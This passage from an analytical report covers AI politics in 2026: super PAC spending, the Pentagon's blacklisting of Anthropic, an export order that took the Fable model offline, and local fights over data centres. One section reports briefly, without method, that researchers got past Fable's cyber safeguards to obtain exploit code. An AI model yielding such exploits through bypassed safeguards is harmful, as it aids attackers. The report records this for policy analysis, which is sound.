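The race does not show whether the spending backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. But Bores had $19 million of friendly advertising, which would lift most candidates, and its effect cannot be separated from that of any backlash. Lasher was also the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him.

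Other results looked bad for the industry too. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its most on any competitive general election, and the candidate lost in November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The progressive magazine In These Times reached the same conclusion in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*.

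The November elections, however, barely tested whether AI money could change the result of a competitive race. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that was cryptocurrency money, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races over the whole cycle, but Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

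Win rates are even less informative. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donating to a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change the result, though it may get the donor a meeting afterwards.

A super PAC can also gain influence without winning elections. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that much of the spending is a signal to other politicians. The spending doesn't deter everyone. In Utah, Doug Fiefia openly attacked the super PACs and won his primary for the state senate. But if a legislator in Ohio sees what happened to Bores and decides not to introduce a bill, no election result or campaign filing will show it.

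Filings also cannot show whether money changed a politician's mind or went to someone who already agreed with the donor. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare how similar legislators voted before and after the spending began, but most votes on AI have not happened yet. Voters may give legislators little guidance on AI, which ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites. Legislators usually have more freedom to please donors on issues that few voters follow closely.

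Companies spend money on lobbying as well as campaigns. In 2024, before any of these AI super PACs existed, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Lobbyists discuss the wording of a bill with the people who write it, and small changes in wording can determine which companies a law covers.

The filings show how few people can pay for a campaign on this scale. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million, more than six times what the group spent against Bores. They say they are defending small companies, but hardly any founder of a small company could spend a comparable sum opposing them. Anthropic could, and it was Bores's ally, but a state legislator who proposes a law that every AI company dislikes will probably have no such help.

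## Federal control over AI companies in 2026

Anthropic had enough money to fight other AI companies over a seat in Congress, but it struggled more with the federal government. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March 2026, and in June a Commerce Department order took its two newest models offline worldwide. In September, Dario Amodei joined President Trump and Anthropic's main rivals in signing a safety pledge at the White House.

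### The Pentagon's demand

By early 2026 the American armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude models in combat. Palantir's Maven Smart System relied on them to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran, according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

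In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. It refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion in the case that followed.

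Both the government and Anthropic had reasonable positions. What an army may do is normally set by law rather than by a supplier's terms of service, and voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. A promise to obey the law also protects people only as well as the law does, and much American surveillance law was written when no agency could read everything it collected.

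When the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree, the Pentagon could have ended their contract, worth an estimated $200 million, and bought from OpenAI, which announced its own deal almost at once. Hegseth went further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned it from the whole government.

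These wider measures caused most of the harm to Anthropic. Its revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year by early March, so the entire contract was worth about 1% of a year's sales. But the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the government's power came mainly from its influence over Anthropic's other customers, and a company with no military contracts could be vulnerable to the same treatment.

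### Two courts disagree

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

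On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the 2018 law by openly holding a customer to its terms of use.

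The majority's fear is reasonable, because the developer of a closed model can change it after the customer has come to depend on it. OpenAI and every other company that sells closed models could do the same, although the unresolved dispute gave the Pentagon more reason to worry about Anthropic. An open model would have solved the Pentagon's problem, because anyone who downloads open weights, including a military, can run their own copy and ignore the developer's wishes.

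On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. But the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by the time Anthropic filed the petition. Courts can limit this kind of power, but a company may lose customers for months before it wins.

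### The order that took Fable offline

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and Mythos had fewer.

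On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect a global kill switch (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

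The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but they had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence work by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. The order also treated letting someone use a model as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that interpretation is questionable. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in America controlled technology can count as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers,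 not the weights or source code.

The government's best reply is that a competitor can use those answers to distil the model, but the export rules already deal with a similar problem. Companies normally sell programs in a form that only a computer can easily read. A skilled engineer can slowly work out the original code from that form, yet the rules don't treat giving it to a foreigner in America as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein infers that members doubted the existing law covered it.

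### Why this model?

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, who defended the order, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputes how serious it was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company gave the same task to eight other models and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

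*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can restrict a model only if it gives an enemy abilities that are not already available elsewhere, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. The second approach is easier to administer, and Hoefer argues that it is less foolish than it sounds because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread.

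If Anthropic's tests are right, neither approach explains the order. The Amazon method was no reason to restrict Fable under the first approach, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The second approach would have required the government to restrict the other eight models as well. Officials may have had a different reason. According to one report, they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would fit the rule about military intelligence. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the subject.

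Spite is another possible explanation for the order. Hegseth celebrated it and said that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. But Anthropic was not the only target. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. When the government sends a company a secret letter and has published no standard, the company can't tell whether officials are worried about its product or angry with its chief executive.

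### The terms of Fable's return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell officials when it found malicious use. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers and a large amount of computing power for government research. It had already been working with federal testers for nearly two years, so not all of this was a concession.

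Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change", according to the technology site Noqta. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the June letter and that none needed to. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reports. The process is hardly voluntary if companies that decline to take part may lose their products.

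Members of both parties were uneasy. Pramila Jayapal, a leading progressive Democrat, objected to ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. The administration was willing to give one AI company a drastic order even though it disliked general rules for such companies.

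Amodei was in an awkward position because, earlier that month, he had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic objected to the procedure rather than to the power itself. Libertarians can reasonably reply that a company asking for such a power can recommend safeguards, but it can't choose which officials will use the power or guarantee that Congress will adopt the safeguards first.

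### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super intelligence" was the president's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

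The accord asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It creates no legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

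The accord is legally weaker than California's SB 53, which allows fines for companies that break their own safety frameworks. It may be stronger in practice, because companies that had watched Fable disappear in June had reason to keep the president happy. But that pressure works only while he cares about the subject, and the public cannot enforce the accord if he loses interest. He can also pressure one company and spare another.

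### Did accelerationists elect a president who slowed AI down?

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* says effective accelerationists brought federal control on themselves. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is their insult for people who want to slow technology down. The article begins with the 2023 manifesto of Marc Andreessen, who backed Trump in the 2024 election along with his business partner Ben Horowitz.

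The charge of hypocrisy or bad judgment is partly fair. Andreessen had warned about government-blessed AI companies, and the administration he supported decided in June which customers could use a leading model. Sacks, an investor who shares much of Andreessen's outlook, defended that decision, then two months later mocked Amodei's proposals as "a DMV for AI". Sacks could argue that a single emergency order is less harmful than a permanent regulator, but a regulator would at least have to publish its standards, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

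"Decel president" is still an exaggeration. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, tried to block state AI laws, let Chinese open models remain legal and promised in September not to "stifle" AI. His administration restrained particular companies at particular moments, most of all the one accelerationists liked least. Some accelerationists may have got roughly the government they wanted, at least until it restrains a company they prefer. It is also uncertain how much they helped elect it, since the investors who supplied money and the anonymous accounts that supplied slogans were only a small part of Trump's coalition.

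### The state as the stronger party

Libertarians can point to all three episodes as evidence that the state has more power than AI companies. Anthropic was one of the richest start-ups in the world and later planned a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Yet a single letter made it withdraw its best products the same evening. No AI company had comparable power over the Commerce Department.

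Four days before the letter arrived, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that politicians of every kind increasingly thought AI "too important to be left to competitive markets". He traced the latest calls for nationalisation partly to Anthropic's statement that an earlier Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Anthropic's description may still be accurate, but a company that describes its product as a potential weapon should expect a government to treat it as one, which helps to explain why Anthropic was so exposed.

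The libertarian account explains the Pentagon dispute less well. Thierer relies on competition among AI companies to limit the state, but in this case competition helped the state. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If the Pentagon had needed Claude and had no alternative, Anthropic could have insisted on its two conditions. Suppliers competing for one very large customer, such as the government, have much less power over it than a single supplier would.

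Andreessen's theory of capture doesn't fit well either. It predicts that officials will protect the leading companies from challengers, but in 2026 they did the most harm to a leading company that had asked for regulation. A libertarian could say that the government was protecting OpenAI, but officials soon restricted OpenAI's new model too. The events better support the older libertarian fear that officials have too much discretion, which doesn't depend on any company having captured them.

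The government's case in court also rested on fear of a company. The appeals court took seriously the possibility that AI models would shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. If the military has this worry about a supplier, it is not clearly the stronger party. It had to remove Claude from its systems, and its order allowed up to 180 days to do so.

### State and corporate power merging

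Progressives can read the same events as a merger of corporate and government power. Goldman says critics have long warned of "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies develop powerful AI in close cooperation with governments. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio ranked control of AI by a few companies as the second-worst problem, behind the danger to human existence. On this view, a few officials and executives were deciding how the army would use AI, with little involvement from Congress, and that matters more than the quarrel between Hegseth and Amodei.

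Researchers at the AI Now Institute had objected to this partnership well before the quarrel. In a 2024 paper with Meredith Whittaker, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that the debate about AI and security focused too much on hypothetical weapons. They were more concerned about surveillance and target selection, for which armies were already using AI. They concluded that it might be necessary to keep commercial models, and the personal data used to train them, entirely separate from military systems.

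That is a much stricter position than Anthropic's, since the company's two conditions ruled out little of the partnership. Claude could help choose targets as long as a person made the final decision. In June Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Critics like Khlaaf think that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over a small part of a deal that neither should have made.

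The merger reading also explains Amazon's part in the June order. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers and sells access to its models. Findings by Amazon's researchers led to the shutdown, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this and said the decision did not rest on a phone call. If the report is right, it gives some support to the progressive claim that cloud companies have power over the developers they fund, although Amazon also lost sales when Fable went offline.

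"Merging" is a poor description of the relationship between the government and Anthropic, because the government blacklisted Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, and Anthropic sued it twice. Anthropic was defending its own conditions, and Judge Lin had a dispute between two separate parties to decide. The word also obscures who is directing whom. Companies asked for federal preemption of state laws and the president tried to deliver it, but in June his officials gave an order and a company obeyed.

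The dispute is also uncomfortable for people who see corporate power as the main danger. For a few weeks in early 2026, a clause in a company's contract was one of the clearest obstacles to the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Progressives can fairly answer that nobody should have to rely on a chief executive's conscience, and OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon supports them. But that answer works only if Congress writes the limits into law. Otherwise, weakening the companies would leave fewer people able to refuse the government.

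Both sides could at least agree that a few officials had wide discretion to reward and punish AI companies, and that each company's position depended heavily on its relations with them. Such an arrangement gives companies a reason to offer favours, which progressives call corruption, and gives officials a reason to demand them, which libertarians call coercion. A company that provides computing power for government research, for instance, could be offering a favour or giving in to a demand.

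### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December.

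The bill has the support of Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would restrain AI companies far more than anything the White House has asked of them. Unlike an audit or a fine, a ban leaves a company little room to adjust its behaviour and continue with the same plan.

It fits less easily with other progressive ideas. The AI Now Institute doubts that AGI is close, and anyone who agrees has little reason to support a law aimed at superintelligence, though they might welcome a pause in data-centre construction. Sanders's earlier proposal for the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies also fits poorly, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose a lot of money by halting the company's research.

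Libertarians object to almost everything in the bill. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any list of warning signs carries this serious risk, because a list broad enough to identify superintelligence early may also include ordinary products. Thierer's general case against government control is even stronger against a department that could forbid a whole line of research.

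Casar moved towards a narrower goal in November, when he called a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect most existing products, but it would need a careful definition, since developers already use AI to help build their next models. Sanders kept to the broader demand, calling AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urging a pause and a ban.

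The bill's most serious problem for progressives is the president's control over the new department. A president normally appoints the head of a federal department and can dismiss them at will. Had the department existed in June 2026, Trump would have chosen its secretary, and his administration, which withdrew Fable by private letter, would have had a law to cite. Supporters who would trust a President Sanders with these powers would also have to trust his successors with them.

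Critics of the June order have suggested safeguards that could also apply to a new department. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Hoefer wants officials to publish which test results lead to which restrictions. Amodei wants third-party assessments before the government can block a model. Together, these safeguards would have made the June order much harder to issue, because the Commerce Department would have had to explain why Fable needed a licence and the other eight models did not.

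They would be less useful against a determined president. Standards can be vague, officials can choose friendly assessors, and judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did in September. Making each order expire unless Congress or a court renews it would give more protection, but it would also weaken a ban that its supporters want to be permanent.

The bill is also a hard case for libertarians, because rejecting the department doesn't remove the power they fear. The Commerce Department took Fable offline without a new agency, using a 2018 law and a letter. If Congress passes nothing, officials can keep trying to use old laws this way, and companies may give in before a court decides whether the law allows it. Libertarians who want to prevent that also need legislation, at least to limit what the government may do to an AI company.

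## Data centres, jobs and workers' bargaining power

Most adults depend on an employer, and a growing number of American towns have had to deal with a company that wants to build a data centre nearby. Progressives see both relationships as cases of concentrated power. Libertarians mostly don't, because a worker can resign and a town can refuse. How much those freedoms help depends on what alternatives the worker or the town has.

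### Losing bargaining power without losing the job

In a pay negotiation, each side's strength depends largely on how well it would do if the talks failed. Suppose a copywriter brings an agency $100,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. If the agency would get nothing without her, the two are $50,000 better off in total when she works there, and an even split of that gain brings her pay to $75,000. If an AI system could do a worse version of her job and earn the agency $20,000 after costs, the gain from employing her falls to $30,000. An even split then brings her pay to only $65,000, even if the agency never installs the system.

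Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built a model of the American economy in which the option to automate jobs keeps wages from rising much even when business is good. Their result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe how often managers consider automation when negotiating pay.

Employers can use monitoring to learn the lowest pay each worker will accept. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal describes ride-hailing companies that use data about drivers to offer them different pay for broadly similar work. A driver who can't see the formula, or what other drivers earn, can't tell whether an offer is low.

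AI can also make a worker's skill less scarce. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers break skilled work into simple tasks so they can hire lower-paid workers, a process called deskilling. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant helped agents resolve 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled gained little. This was good for novices and probably for customers, but the best agents had helped train a system that made them easier to replace. The study raises the question of whether companies should pay workers for such data.

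### What the Hollywood writers won

Film and television writers were among the first workers to bargain over generative AI. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023. The Guild had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. After 148 days the studios agreed to four main terms:

- AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay for turning it into a script.
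- A company can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it with the company's consent.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The Guild kept the right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

The first term dealt directly with deskilling. Without it, a studio could have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite. The contract didn't ban AI or guarantee anyone a job, and it left training unresolved. Michigan Public (2023) reported that members approved it with 99% in favour.

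The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds a rule on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild, which can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. This is a modest gain, because the rule doesn't guarantee that writers will be paid.

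The Guild had more urgent problems in 2026. Its health fund was running short, partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had work. The companies agreed to put in $280 million more over four years, and writers accepted new premiums and higher deductibles. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). The Guild does not blame AI for the lost jobs. Its AI terms protect writers hired for a script, but they don't require studios to commission scripts.

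The AI Now Institute wrote in its 2023 report that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable", and the writers' strike supports that claim. But few other workers could repeat the strike, because only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union and hardly any can shut down an industry as the writers did.

A libertarian could also object that the Guild is a cartel, since its members agree not to undercut one another. American law exempts unions from antitrust rules on the theory that a single worker has little bargaining power against a large employer, but the exemption does not help a writer outside the Guild who would rewrite AI drafts for less money.

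### Amazon's plan for Wilmington

Towns bargain with companies much as workers do. Wilmington, Ohio, a city of nearly 13,000 people, had one of the best-documented data-centre fights of 2026. Amazon wanted to build a $4 billion campus there on 471 acres near homes and farmland. It asked for a 30-year tax abatement, according to WVXU's *Amazon proposes $4B data center in Wilmington, seeks tax abatement* (2025).

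*Data Center FAQs* (2026), published by the Clinton County Port Authority, the local development agency, sets out the case for the project. Amazon would create at least 100 permanent jobs and more than 200 construction jobs lasting five years or longer. The schools would get $1 million a year, and the city a similar sum plus $1.5 million at the start. Amazon would also pay for about $25 million of public infrastructure, including a water tower and a replacement for a failing water main. These are substantial benefits for a city that expects its population to shrink.

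If the annual payments lasted 30 years, the package would total about $87 million, or roughly 2% of Amazon's planned investment. Whether that was a good deal for Wilmington depends on how much tax the city would give up. Wilmington had no say in the sales tax exemption that the state had already granted the project. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks* reports that Ohio expects such exemptions to cost it $142 million in the next fiscal year, and that data centres create a small fraction of the permanent jobs that traditional factories do.

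Residents worried about noise, years of construction, and demand for water and electricity. The worry about water looks weakest. Wilmington pays for 7 million gallons a day from a reservoir and has never used half of that. Its treatment plant has less spare capacity, with a permit for 4 million gallons a day and average production of up to 2.8 million.

The Port Authority argued that electricity prices depend on demand across a grid covering all or part of 13 states, so Wilmington's bills would rise whether or not it accepted the project. It wrote that "the costs are distributed, but the benefits are concentrated" in the towns that host data centres. This is a sensible reason for one town to accept, but every other town on the grid has the same reason, so all of them could accept data centres and end up with higher bills than if they had all refused.

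Secrecy further weakened the town's bargaining position. The Port Authority said companies compare many sites at once and often drop communities that can't keep their plans private. The council annexed and rezoned the land in August 2025, but Jessica Sharp, who lives about 200 feet from the site, didn't hear about the project until mid-November, when a neighbour told her. She told WYSO that it seemed like "a done deal". According to WYSU (2026), another resident, Lacey Cluley, said, "We should be setting the price, not them."

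### What the organisers achieved

Sharp helped organise Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development, which gave the council information from experts and held its own town hall. In May 2026 she and other residents sued the city, arguing that it hadn't given the public proper notice. A federal judge ruled in July that the city had to redo three ordinances before deciding on Amazon's plan, and that the planning commission had to let people speak. WYSO's *Federal judge* (2026) reports that the families had already spent $54,000 on lawyers.

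The council then held a new hearing and unanimously rezoned the site again. It used an emergency clause, which made the change effective immediately and, opponents said, harder to challenge in a referendum. Another lawsuit challenged the clause, and a judge ordered a seven-day pause, according to WCPO's *Resident sues Wilmington over emergency legislation tied to Amazon data center rezoning*. In the same month, the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a separate ballot measure to restrict data centres in the city (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

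On 3 November about 80% of Wilmington's voters voted against rezoning four parcels of land for data centres, none of them on Amazon's site (The Highland County Press, *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*). Later that month the city was considering a 20-year agreement to reserve water and sewer capacity for Amazon's campus (Shakur, 2026, *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*). By 30 November Amazon's plan had been approved, but opponents' appeals were pending (Christian, 2026, *We don’t want to live here anymore*).

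The organisers had won a fairer procedure and delayed the project, but they hadn't stopped it. Besides Amazon, they faced Wilmington's elected council, which supported the project. Most of the residents' legal complaints were about the city's conduct. A libertarian could reasonably describe this as another case of officials helping a large company.

Organisers elsewhere in Ohio did better when they could put the right question to voters. In Trenton, a ban blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for a different Amazon project, according to Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. The village of Ashville had also used an emergency clause, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to send a data-centre referendum to the elections board (Court News Ohio, *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*), and voters sided with the opponents. In Independence,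 Missouri, by contrast, a judge kept more than $6 billion of tax breaks for an AI data centre off the ballot, KCUR (2026) reported.

### The AI Now Institute's toolkit

The AI Now Institute wants more towns to refuse data centres. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) sets out policies, developed with dozens of community groups, for "stopping, slowing, and restricting" them. The institute calls data centres' relationship with their neighbours "extractive" because they use local water, power and tax money and deliver less growth than promised. The toolkit also includes weaker protections for towns that can't get the strongest policies. Local Progress (2026), a network of local officials, has adapted it for members whose communities already have a data centre or expect one.

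The toolkit connects local complaints to the institute's larger argument about the hyperscalers. Its federal proposals include barring large technology companies from owning both energy companies and data centres. A town can't change that ownership by negotiating a better noise limit.

Some towns prefer to bargain for money or public works. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that St. Louis got a developer to pay roughly $15 million towards public Wi-Fi and other projects. But Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute told the outlet that communities and developers don't usually meet on "an even playing field", and that local coalitions find it hard to hold a developer to its promises. The benefits can also disappear if the company sells the site or goes bankrupt.

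If enough towns refuse data centres, those still willing to negotiate can ask for more, just as a strike improves writers' terms by leaving studios with nobody else to hire. An outright ban rules out that bargaining. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, chose a middle course, requiring developers that want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

### What the November elections showed

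Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 votes were only advisory, so Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, exaggerates in saying that voters had banned or halted construction in all of them.

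Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Places where organisers have collected enough signatures are likely to be more hostile to data centres than average, but the opposition extends beyond them. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported restrictions in ten cities and villages and won in all ten.

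Democrats took control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue. Ruddock (2026) describes the result in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, but warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

It is harder to tell whether voters were objecting to concentrated power or to noise and high bills. Someone who votes against a data centre near their home may not object to Amazon owning one in the next county. *Smart Republicans Are Terrified* (Winsor, 2026) cites a poll in which 65% of voters agreed that AI executives belong to "a corrupt elite", but the question included that phrase, which probably increased agreement.

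### The libertarian answer

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* argues that technology makes workers more productive, and that if their employer won't pay them for it, a competitor will. Cheap AI could also let one person do work that used to require a firm. A copywriter, for example, might handle her own design, accounts and sales, and leave her agency.

The table adds these possibilities to the earlier example, still assuming that the copywriter and the agency split the gains evenly.

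| Situation | What she brings in | What she could earn elsewhere | What the agency could earn without her | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| AI can do a poor version of her job | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 |
| AI also makes her more productive | $120,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| AI also lets her work for herself | $120,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $85,000 |

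In the third row she produces $20,000 more than before AI and gets none of it. Her pay rises above its old level only when she can earn more on her own. So Andreessen's argument holds if AI improves workers' alternatives enough to offset how much it improves their employers' alternatives. That seems plausible for a copywriter with her own clients, but less so for a warehouse worker, who can't start a competing business with AI alone. Even for the copywriter, thousands of others might go freelance at the same time and push down the price of copy.

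Libertarians can also object to local vetoes. The economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko have long argued that local building restrictions make housing scarce and expensive, which benefits people who already own a house. Restrictions on data centres could similarly benefit companies that already own them by making computing scarce. The AI Now Institute's own point that scarce computing fetches higher prices supports this objection.

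Local bans on data centres could hurt new cloud companies more than hyperscalers, which is a serious problem for progressives who want both fewer data centres and weaker hyperscalers. Amazon expects to invest $23 billion in Ohio by 2030 and can look for another site if Trenton refuses it, while a new cloud company with a single planned site might not survive a ban. Some of the Ohio bans apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts, but a newcomer would need one larger than that to compete in training large models.

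The objection has limits, though. A libertarian who defends a landowner's right to sell to Amazon should also care about noise that reaches the neighbours' property. A 30-year tax abatement isn't a free-market policy either. A town could drop the abatement, make the company pay for the damage it causes and let it decide whether the project is still worthwhile.

### What the job figures show

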